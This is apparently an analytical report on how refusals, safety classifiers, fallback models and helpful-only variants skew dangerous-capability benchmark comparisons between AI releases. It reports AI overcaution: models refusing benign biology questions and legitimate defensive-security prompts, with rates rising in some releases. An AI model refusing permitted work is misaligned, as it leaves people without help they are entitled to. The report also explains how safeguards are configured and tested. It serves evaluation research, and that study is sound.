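| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 117 | 76.2% | 2 of 93 | 93.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 | 0.0% | 5 of 93 | 88.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench because it refused in 106 of 117 runs. It succeeded in the other 11, so its refusal-corrected score is 100%. The uncorrected score makes it look as if OpenAI's models lost nearly all their cyber ability between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although their BOTS v1 results improved.

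The true figure is probably lower. Sol scored 87.2% on Cybench after the testers' account passed an OpenAI verification check. But its BOTS v1 score fell to 78.8% over the same period, so other things may also have changed, and *Beyond Success Rate* does not attribute the difference to verification alone.

Defensive work can also trigger refusals. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports on 2,390 real prompts from students defending computer systems in a competition. Models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems and 34.3% about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. These were single chat prompts, so refusals do not require tools or a long task. However, the underlying paper, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), tested older models (Claude 3.5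 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024).

Whether a model refuses a hazard test can depend as much on how the benchmark presents its targets as on the skill it tests. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on offensive agentic tasks involving weaknesses in websites. In realistic settings, six models refused at most 5% of tasks, while GPT-5.2 refused 62%. On simple test pages that appeared to belong to real organisations, refusal rates ranged from 3% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task on those pages and none in the realistic settings.

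### Changing tests between generations

Jones and colleagues note that leading models score close to the maximum on many knowledge benchmarks, and that agentic benchmarks are replacing them. But if a developer tests one release with multiple-choice questions and the next with agentic tasks, refusals may start to affect the results at the same time as the model changes.

Analysts who would not compare a multiple-choice score directly with an agentic one might still compare each with the score that the model's general capability predicts. Suppose that the older release matches its prediction on WMDP, and the newer one falls far below its prediction on a set of agentic tasks, most of which it refuses. Hazardous capability would seem to have fallen behind general capability in the new generation, but the gap may be due to the change of test. Running both releases on both tests would show whether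 the older model also falls short on the agentic tasks. If it does not, the evaluator still has to find out whether the new release has lost ability or refuses more.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) already uses two formats to assess a coding model's cyber risk, the multiple-choice questions from WMDP and three agentic benchmarks. In the agentic tests, the model gets ten attempts at each challenge and passes if any of them succeeds, so occasional refusals have little effect on its score. A model that refused half its attempts at random, and succeeded on the rest, would still pass 99.9% of the challenges. But a model that refused every attempt at a particular challenge would fail it, even if it were able to solve it.

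Epifantsev and colleagues recommend pairing multiple-choice scores with open-ended ones. If a model compares similarly with its predecessors in both formats, refusals are unlikely to explain the result, unless the model refuses heavily in both. Disagreement between the formats is harder to interpret, because open questions may be more difficult and agentic tasks also require skill with tools. A harmless test in the same two formats provides a baseline. If a model loses 9 points on general knowledge without the answer options, and 30 on hazardous knowledge, the change of format alone doesn't account for the extra 21 points, and refusal is the obvious candidate.

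### Is multiple choice the better measure?

If telling a model to answer with a letter suppresses refusals, evaluators might prefer multiple choice for every comparison across generations. This is reasonable when they want to test for specific knowledge and no filter blocks the questions. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores mainly measure knowledge.

The drawback is that recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing it, which may explain some of the MMLU gap. Faulty questions also explain some of it. When Gringras removed three questions whose wording still referred to missing options, the gap in direct questioning fell from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

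Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether a model can carry out a long task. Liu and colleagues point out that high scores on virology questions show expert-level knowledge, but not whether a model can use it in work with many steps and tools. If a new release became much better at planning and using software without learning any new biology, its WMDP score would barely change, and an analyst who relied on that score would miss the increase in dangerous ability.

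Agentic tests can also reward recall. BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points without tools or access to the evidence. Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6% under the same conditions, although it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the full test. The share of a score that could come from memory therefore differs between models, even on a test designed to measure investigation.

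Evaluators who need to measure agentic ability can keep the task and test a version of the model that does not refuse it, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol on the DNA-screening task.

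## How much does refusal behaviour change between and after releases?

Refusals lower hazard scores, but how much they distort comparisons between releases depends largely on how much refusal rates change. If every release refused the same questions equally often, the distortion would be small. Suppose a model's true score rises from 50% to 60% between two releases, and both refuse 40% of the questions regardless of difficulty. With refusals counted as wrong, the scores are 30% and 36%, which are too low but still show an improvement. If the newer release refuses 70% instead, it scores 18%, and the improvement looks like a steep decline.

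### From one release to the next

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts in three tiers. A model should refuse the 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics. It should discuss the 149 prompts on dual-use research (legitimate work that someone could misuse) only with verified researchers. The other 144 concern harmless biology, some of it close to the dangerous topics. The BioTIER-refuse score is the share of dangerous and dual-use prompts that a model refuses, and the BioTIER-permit score is the share of harmless prompts that it answers.

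Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9–12% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts, and its Gemini 3 models refused about 45–54%. The refusal rate for OpenAI's models rose from 11–26% in the GPT-4 series to 47–73% in the GPT-5 series. Changes this large could easily reverse the apparent direction of progress on a hazard test.

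Refusals did not keep rising, however. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both refused about 73%, the same as OpenAI's older o3, and GPT-5.5 refused 67%. Refusals also varied with model size within a generation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28%, while the larger Opus 4 refused more than 90%, because Anthropic reserved its strongest protections for its most capable models. An analyst comparing generations would therefore see a large increase in caution in the Sonnet line, where Sonnet 4.6 refused 96%, but almost none in the Opus line, where Opus 4.6 refused 94%. All these figures describe the models' behaviour in 2026, which may differ from how the older ones behaved at launch.

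In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used matched prompts to separate the effect of risk on refusal from the effect of the task. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the protein and the organism it came from. The benign version concerns an ordinary human protein, the borderline version concerns a protein from a more dangerous organism, and the dual-use version concerns a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. In May 2026 they ran the 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

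The panel included three successive Claude Opus releases. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* page, a public results table from the company behind the benchmark, adds Opus 4.8:

| Release | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% |
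| Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% | 83% |

Refusal behaviour did not change between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that 4.6 had usually refused. Opus 4.8 seems to have partly reversed this increase, but two of the three AI judges that classified its replies were new, which may explain some of the drop in refusals.

BioTIER-refuse scores barely reflected these changes, at 94.1% for Opus 4.6, 95.5% for Opus 4.7 and 94.9% for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.7 answered only 79% of the harmless prompts, while most of the other heavily safeguarded Claude models answered 86% to 89%. The new release's effect on a hazard score would therefore have depended on the test. Opus 4.6 already refused nearly all openly dangerous questions, so additional refusals could barely have lowered the score on a test made up of them. They could have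 lowered it much more on a test like WMDP, whose questions stay close to dangerous knowledge without asking for it.

Models with similar refusal rates can also refuse different things. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of RefusalBench's programming tasks and 57% of its protein structure prediction tasks. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused programming tasks less often than most kinds of design work. An evaluator therefore cannot use a model's refusal rate on BioTIER or RefusalBench to correct its score on another test.

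### After release

Marshall and colleagues retested one leading model from each of four developers on July 2, 2026, while they were finishing the BioTIER paper. They used the same prompts and grading as in May.

| Model | Refused in May | Refused on July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

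GPT-5.5's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in May but 21 points lower in July. Two teams comparing the two models a few weeks apart could have disagreed about which was more cautious. None of the four models' BioTIER-permit scores moved by more than about 2 points, so a test of ordinary biology would not have revealed the change.

All of Gemini's refusals in May came from the model, but in July nearly all of them were blocks by Google's systems. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) attributes this to a new or stricter safeguard around the model rather than a change in the model itself.

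Four models are a small sample, but SecureBio has since begun running BioTIER regularly on models from ten developers. Most were steady between October 6 and November 5, 2026. The clearest exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous and dual-use ones. Anthropic had been working to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. Grok 4.7's BioTIER-refuse score moved in the opposite direction from Gemini's, falling from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to changes in how many requests the providers' systems blocked.

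A month of stability is weak evidence of stability between releases half a year apart. But it suggests that refusal rates usually hold steady for weeks and then jump when a provider changes something. Averaging several runs from the same week would not reveal such a jump.

### The access path

An access path is the route by which a tester reaches a model, including the app or programming interface (API), any agent software, the account's permissions and any filters. Two testers can see different refusal rates from the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) if they use different access paths.

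Weidener and colleagues argue that the large differences between companies on RefusalBench reflect access paths more than weights. After adjusting for task and risk level, they found that the odds of refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. This estimate is imprecise (the plausible range is about 6 to 78) because it rests on only 18 models. It also can't establish whether the refusals come from the access path or the weights, since a company might train all its models to be cautious.

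Their other evidence is more specific. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models, 2,218 had the same reason code, "safety policy", which would be consistent with a filter that returns standard messages. The scoring rules automatically assigned that code to any reply that a filter had blocked, but judges could also assign it to a refusal in the model's own words, so the code alone doesn't show that a filter was responsible. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any model should refuse, every refusal by an Anthropic model was a filter block.

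Weidener's team also ran a sample of the tasks with four other system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. A filter that ignores the system prompt would produce such stable rates. However, the Anthropic models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt in the sample under every system prompt, so only their refusal rates on benign prompts could vary.

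*BioSecBench-Refusal* gives more direct evidence because it logs filter blocks and model refusals separately. When GPT-5.5 received the legitimate biology tasks as ordinary requests, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of them and the model refused 4%. The filter acts first, so the model might have refused some of the blocked tasks if the filter had been off.

The filters seem to respond mainly to wording. Across the 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates on the legitimate tasks and on the tasks with a concealed hazard were correlated at 0.91. Nearly all the combinations refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The legitimate tasks contained words such as "pathogen", while the real hazards were hidden in attached data. Rewording a hazard benchmark's questions could therefore be enough to change how many of them a model answers.

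Agent software can change the refusal rate of a single model. When LatchBio ran Claude Fable 5.1 on the biology benchmark SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time with the agent software Pi and 16.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Fable 5.1 refused more often with Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tried, but the earlier Claude Opus 5 refused more often with Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity. No single fixed correction for the software would therefore have worked for both models. The jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench score after its testers passed an OpenAI verification check suggests that account permissions matter too.

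### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for selected users. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

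Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but that figure covers all users, most of whom were not asking about biology. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release it sooner for other work.

The response a tester received depended on how they accessed the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while the API refused them unless the tester had enabled that fallback. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer.

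The fallback also affected general capability scores. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran its Intelligence Index with the fallback enabled and recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The share was only 2% on GDPval-AA, the company's test of office-style work. On a virology benchmark, the share at launch was probably close to 100%.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts on them and retrained the classifier to match. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

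That figure describes the requests Anthropic's users make, many of which concern health or education. Fable 5 still passed dual-use requests to the fallback model, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which are the subjects of most biological hazard tests. The update could therefore have let Fable 5 answer more questions itself on a general science test while the fallback model still answered almost all of those on a virology test.

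By then, the fallback model had also changed. Flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, which Anthropic had released after Fable 5 but considers less capable in biology. Opus 5's own flagged cybersecurity exchanges go to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. So the fallback can be a newer model, and more than two models can contribute to one score.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms, partly because they now let users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop attacks that exploit them. This change alone could cause a jump in scores between the two releases on a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, but not on one that requires working attacks.

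### What a fallback does to the score

Let f be the share of questions that go to the fallback model, A the new model's accuracy and B the fallback model's accuracy. If the classifier flags questions without regard to difficulty, the expected score S is:

S = (1 − f)A + fB

Unless f is 0 or 1, or the two models are equally accurate, S is neither model's score. Subtracting B from both sides shows what happens to a comparison between generations:

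S − B = (1 − f)(A − B)

If the fallback model is also the predecessor in the comparison, the measured difference is only 1 − f of the true difference, where f is the fraction of questions that fall back. Suppose the new model would score 80% on a hazard test and its predecessor 60%. If 90% of questions fall back, the measured score is 62%, and a 20-point gain looks like a 2-point gain. That score looks like an ordinary result, whereas scoring the fallback questions as zero would give a suspicious 8%.

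Under the formula, later changes can also move the score while the new model's weights stay the same. If an update cut fallbacks on this test by 85%, f would fall from 0.9 to 0.135 and the score would rise from 62% to about 77%. If the developer instead left f at 0.9 and switched to a fallback model that scores 70%, the score would be 71%.

Publishing a score both with and without the fallback can show how much the fallback model contributes. The testing company Vals AI did this for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives the results as 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with every refusal counted as a failure. If both scores come from the same run, the older model, Opus 4.8, accounts for the 37.6-point difference, or about 40% of the correct answers.

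The two scores also set limits on f. At least 37.6% of the questions must have fallen back, because Opus 4.8 got that many right. At most 44.4% can have fallen back, because Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. The zero-scored result put Fable 5 94th on the leaderboard, a rank that reflects the classifier far more than the model's grasp of science.

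The assumption that difficulty plays no part will often be wrong. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results on SRE Bench, named after the work of keeping online services running. A fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with this help and 10.69% when every assisted task counted as a failure, or 60 and 28 solved tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). The flagged tasks may have been harder, the fallback models may have been weaker, or the change of model may have disrupted the work. These figures cannot separate these explanations, so 42% is not a safe estimate of how Fable 5.1 would have done on the whole test.

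When difficulty does matter, the formula still holds if A is the new model's accuracy on the unflagged questions and B is the fallback model's accuracy on the flagged ones, but each number then covers only part of the test. LatchBio ran into this problem when it compared Fable 5.1 with Opus 5. Fable 5.1 nearly always refused tasks involving pathogens, never refused those involving laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish, and on one benchmark answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio found it hard to quantify the difference in ability and described individual tasks instead.

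Long tasks make it even harder to attribute a result to one model, because the classifier may intervene after the new model has started. In LatchBio's tests outside biosecurity, most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. If a fallback model finishes such a task, the result reflects the work of both models.

### Dates and access paths

A model's name and its place in the release sequence are poor guides to how much it refuses. Refusals rose sharply from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and then levelled off. They rose with Opus 4.7 and apparently eased with Opus 4.8. They also changed several times, in both directions, while a model's name stayed the same. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the newer of two releases refuses more, or use a smooth trend to correct for refusals.

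A usable hazard score needs a test date and an access path as well as a model name. For Fable 5, the access path would have to include whether the fallback was enabled, which model served as the fallback, and, for agentic tasks, which agent software was used. Developers also choose whether to test with safeguards on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page states that its scores for Fable 5.2 were measured with safeguards on unless noted.

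Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, gives part of this information. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply, and runs models with downloadable weights on its own machines without classifiers. This realistically reflects what a determined user could reach, but a change in score between a company's downloadable model and its next proprietary one could come entirely from the filters.

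## Which version of a model do developers and outside testers score?

Developers can test a model with all its safeguards on, with some of them off, or in a variant that was not trained to refuse. Outside testers can do the same if the developer lets them. The hazard scores from these versions carry the same model name but measure different things.

| Version | What can still hide the model's ability | What the score is evidence of |
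|---|---|---|
| Production model | Learned refusals, classifiers and any fallback | What an ordinary user can get |
| Classifiers off | Learned refusals | What someone who gets past the outside filters can get |
| Helpful-only ("railfree") | Very little | What the model is able to do |

### The case for each version

To measure how much a new release adds to the risk from ordinary users, testers should use the production model. The results include the effect of the safeguards those users will meet, and anyone with an account can repeat the test. Anthropic applies this reasoning to Fable 5, the public version, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In cybersecurity tests, Fable 5's classifiers consistently flagged the work and handed it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, and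 published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, with safeguards off. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in a browser component, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones on average and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of the same test. A tester with access only to the public models, and with the fallback switched on, would have seen hardly any change from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, although the same weights scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with safeguards off.

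Users of the same production model can also have different safeguards, and the choice of which safeguards to test can reverse a comparison between generations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and looser ones under Daybreak Blue, an arrangement for authorised cyber defence. On cyber red-teaming tasks, in which the model attacks a system to test its defences, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 8% and GPT-6 Astra 7.4% without Daybreak Blue. With it, they completed 66% and 76.9%. Both settings are in real use, but the newer model looks slightly weaker without Daybreak Blue and clearly stronger with it.

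The argument for testing helpful-only variants is that safeguards will not stop everyone. Anthropic judges that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Classifiers running on Anthropic's servers would not limit a stolen copy. To decide how strong its safeguards should be, a developer therefore needs to know what the model can do without them.

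Helpful-only variants have drawbacks too. Only the developer of a closed model can make one, so few outsiders can check the result. The variant also isn't quite the model the developer releases, so its ability may differ.

Testing with the classifiers off has the narrower purpose of checking whether the model's learned refusals work, which testers can't find out while the classifiers are on. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. The model without classifiers also measures ability well enough on tests where it refuses little, and it is close to what the developer will ship. On tests where it refuses a lot, the score doesn't show what the model could do or what users get.

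### GPT-6.2 Astra in several versions

SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is unusually informative because it compares versions built on the same checkpoint. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, reported its first findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

On VCT, the virology test, the version hardly mattered. Four variants scored between about 59% and 62%. These are refusal-corrected results.

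On the agentic DNA-screening task, the refusal rate depended almost entirely on the version tested. The railfree variant refused nothing, and the first version with classifiers off refused 2.1% of requests. The updated version with classifiers off and all three production configurations refused everything. GPT-6 Astra had also refused everything with its classifiers off. An evaluator can therefore reach three different conclusions about the change between generations, depending on the versions compared. In the table below, refusals count as zero.

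| Versions compared | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off, first version of GPT-6.2 Astra | 0% | Up to about 68% | Very large rise |
| Classifiers off, updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra | 0% | 0% | None |
| Railfree | 72.8% | 69.8% | Fall of 3 points |

The 68% is an estimate, because SecureBio's summary gives a refusal rate for the first version but no task score. The estimate assumes that this version did as well as the railfree one whenever it didn't refuse. The real figure may well be lower, because in some runs the model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping, and the grader may not have given full credit for that. Even half the estimate, 34%, would look like a large increase from zero.

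The railfree results are the best evidence about ability here, and they are also nearly flat over a longer period. OpenAI reports that SecureBio measured 72.6% for the helpful-only checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before GPT-6 Astra, so three consecutive generations scored 72.6%, 72.8% and 69.8%. A 3-point drop on one agentic task is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse at it, but a large gain in ability is very hard to reconcile with these scores.

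SecureBio's other tests don't suggest a large jump either. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model scored about 3 points higher on VCT and slightly higher on HPCT, which covers high-concern pathogens. It scored lower on MBCT, which covers molecular biology, and on WCB, which covers rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio calls the changes mixed and sees no distinct step change in biological ability.

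The first classifiers-off version would have misled an evaluator about the model's ability, but its low refusal rate showed that the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared on this task, leaving the classifiers as the only safeguard. Neither of the other kinds of version could have exposed this weakness, because the production safeguards blocked every request before the model's own refusals mattered, and the railfree variant had no refusals to begin with.

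It is less clear what a high score on this task means outside the test. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio evaluation on the same subject from its system cards because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically. That doubt applies equally to all versions, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it limits what can be inferred about real danger from the 70% score.

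### Different versions in one system card

Anthropic uses more than one version of a model within a single set of biological tests. For Mythos 5, it ran three automated tests related to known biological weapons, including VCT, on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It used the same snapshot for red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, and for uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's work. Two other automated tests are early indicators of the skills novel weapons would require. In these, the model makes predictions about RNA sequences and about harmless viruses used in gene therapy. Anthropic found that refusals did not lower the results on these two tests, and ran them on the final Mythos 5.

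This is a sensible way to assess one model. People will use the final version, so it is the better choice wherever refusals don't interfere, and the helpful-only snapshot covers the cases where they do. Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions' performance, but expects their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

The practice complicates discriminant analysis, however. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results, including those on ordinary capability benchmarks, come from the final snapshots. An analyst who plots Mythos 5's VCT score against its general capability would therefore be pairing a helpful-only hazard score with a general score from a different, later version. If the later version had improved, the model's hazard score would look slightly low for its general ability, even with no refusals in either result.

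Readers can't allow for this from the charts alone, because the charts don't name the version. The card states that it will clearly note whether each evaluation used Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and it generally does. It is harder to find out whether a Mythos 5 score came from the helpful-only or the final version. The caption on the chart of known-weapon results names the three tests but not the version, and the accompanying text refers only to "Claude Mythos 5". Readers have to go back several pages, to the description of methods, to learn that the scores came from the helpful-only snapshot.

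Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is less clear. It says that red teaming, uplift trials and the known-weapon tests were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", so "several scores shown" come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, but it doesn't list which ones. Two pages earlier, the summary says that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. These statements contradict each other, and the chart captions again don't name a version.

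The uncertainty affects comparisons between the two releases. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, so only Mythos 5.1 passed that threshold on the first task. The comparison is fair if both sets of scores come from helpful-only snapshots. But if Mythos 5.1's scores come from its final version, refusals may have lowered them, in which case its gain on the first task could be larger than it appears and its drop on the second might not be real. The same uncertainty applies to the VCT scores of successive Claude models.

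Anthropic's decision didn't depend on which version was scored. It gave both releases the safeguards for models that could help people produce known weapons, mainly because of red teaming and the strength of earlier models. The ambiguity matters much more to an outside analyst who builds a trend from the numbers in the charts.

OpenAI also divides its biological tests between model versions. Its framework's High danger threshold covers help that would let novices create known threats. The Critical threshold covers help for experts developing new threats, or a model that could carry out the whole process without people. For the Critical tests, OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only version in areas where it has trained its models to refuse.

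On several of these tests, it gives results for both the ordinary GPT-6 Astra and a new helpful-only model, and neither version always scores higher. In one test, models predict how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein. The ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, and OpenAI used the higher figure. In another, models predict unpublished laboratory measurements on viruses. The ordinary version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences this small may be due to chance, but whether the score appears to rise or fall from GPT-5.6 Sol depends on which version is used.

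Taking the higher of two results makes sense for a safety threshold, where underestimating a model is the worse mistake. But it can slightly bias a comparison over time if evaluators test two versions of the new model and only one of the old, because the new model then has two chances to score high by chance.

### When refusals count as successes

For the tests at its High threshold, OpenAI instead scores a version that refuses some questions. It then calculates a second result, which it calls the refusal-adjusted score, by counting every refusal as a correct answer. The name is easily confused with a refusal-corrected result, which leaves out the refused questions.

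With p as the chance of a correct answer and r as the chance of refusal, and with T as the true score, the expected refusal-adjusted score U is:

U = average of (1 − r)p + r = T + average of r(1 − p)

The last term cannot be negative, so on average U is an upper bound on the true score. The zero-scored result Z is a lower bound if refusals earn no credit. Apart from chance errors, the true score therefore lies between Z and U, which differ by the refusal rate.

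OpenAI gives both limits for GPT-6 Astra on four tests. The refusal-corrected results below are calculated from these limits, assuming that refused answers scored zero.

| Test | Zero-scored | Refusal-corrected | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab protocols) | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
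| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab protocols) | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

For three of the tests, how refusals are scored does not change the decision. GPT-6 Astra is above the threshold on VCT and TroubleshootingBench even if every refusal counts as a failure, and below it on ProtocolQA even if every refusal counts as a success. The ProtocolQA result is the most reassuring kind for a model that refuses, because refusals cannot be the reason it scored below the threshold.

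GPT-6 Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test. It scores 63.3% if refusals count as wrong and 90.0% if they count as right. To reach 80%, it would have needed to answer 10 of those 16 correctly. This seems likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless the refused questions were much harder. OpenAI counts the test as passed, which puts the model above the threshold on three of four tests, and treats the model as High as a precaution.

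Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit on a model's score, which is a cautious basis for deciding on safeguards but a poor one for comparing generations. Suppose that two releases would both score 30% if they never refused. The older one refuses nothing, and the newer one refuses a quarter of the questions, regardless of difficulty. The newer release scores 47.5% if refusals count as successes, an apparent gain of 17.5 points, and 22.5% if they count as failures, an apparent loss of 7.5 points.

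OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused notably more than its predecessors on some of the High tests, and that some reported scores jumped sharply as a result. It attributes the jumps mostly to safety training, not to changes in ability. OpenAI's separate tests of refusal behaviour fit this explanation. The safety score for responses to dual-use biology prompts, measured without outside filters, rose from 0.911 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.970 for GPT-6 Astra.

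Mixing the two adjustments can reverse a trend. SecureBio's refusal-corrected VCT score for GPT-6.2 Astra is about 61%, which is roughly 2 points below OpenAI's refusal-adjusted score for GPT-6 Astra (63.1%) but 5 points above OpenAI's zero-scored result for the same model (55.8%). SecureBio's own refusal-corrected score for GPT-6 Astra is 57.8%. The resulting gain of about 3 points is more reliable because one organisation ran both models and scored them by the same rule.

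### What outside testers can get

Outside testers need the developer's help to test anything other than the production model. SecureBio says in its published principles that it tests pre-release snapshots as close as possible to the version the developer will deploy, safeguards included. It also asks for snapshots without safety filters or safety training, to measure what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. It promises to disclose which configuration it used for each evaluation and to say publicly when its access was inadequate. These commitments expand on a shared standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testers. Readers of Anthropic's charts would benefit from seeing the tested configuration next to each score.

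SecureBio's access to OpenAI's models widened during 2026. The GPT-5.5 checkpoints it tested in April still had their learned refusals. Three specialists questioned them for about 22 hours. In two of the specialists' own areas of virology, the checkpoints refused so readily that SecureBio had difficulty gauging their knowledge.

SecureBio's specialists used the railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol for their manual tests, which let them explore what the model knew without having to work around its refusals. GPT-6 Astra also came in a railfree version, along with a pre-release checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. Expert conversations with these models would therefore not be directly comparable with those for GPT-5.5 and earlier models. A later model could seem more knowledgeable to the specialists just because it answered their questions.

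Even when testers have access to the right version, the older model's score can change between reports. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on WCB, about 9 points above GPT-5.5. That implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5, whose pre-release checkpoint had scored 53.2%. On ReproBAIT, which asks a model to rebuild published biological AI tools, SecureBio first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original performance on average. In OpenAI's later card the figure is 69%, for the six tasks on which SecureBio compared it with GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra recovered 83% on those tasks, a gain of 14 points, but comparing its score with the earlier 82% would show a gain of only 1 point.

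OpenAI warns in its card that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch. An analyst who takes each model's score from its launch document could therefore find a different trend from one who takes all the scores from the newest card.

Britain's AISI separates ability from safeguards by testing them on different versions. For the Mythos 5 release, Anthropic gave it early checkpoints to measure cyber ability and the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards to test how well they resist attack. But an early checkpoint may lack some of the training the final model receives. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 solved a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, matching an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It failed to solve a simulated industrial control system that Mythos Preview had solved in 3 of 10.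 The failure could reflect a real weakness, chance or the unfinished state of the checkpoint, and AISI drew no strong conclusion about the model's ability in such environments.

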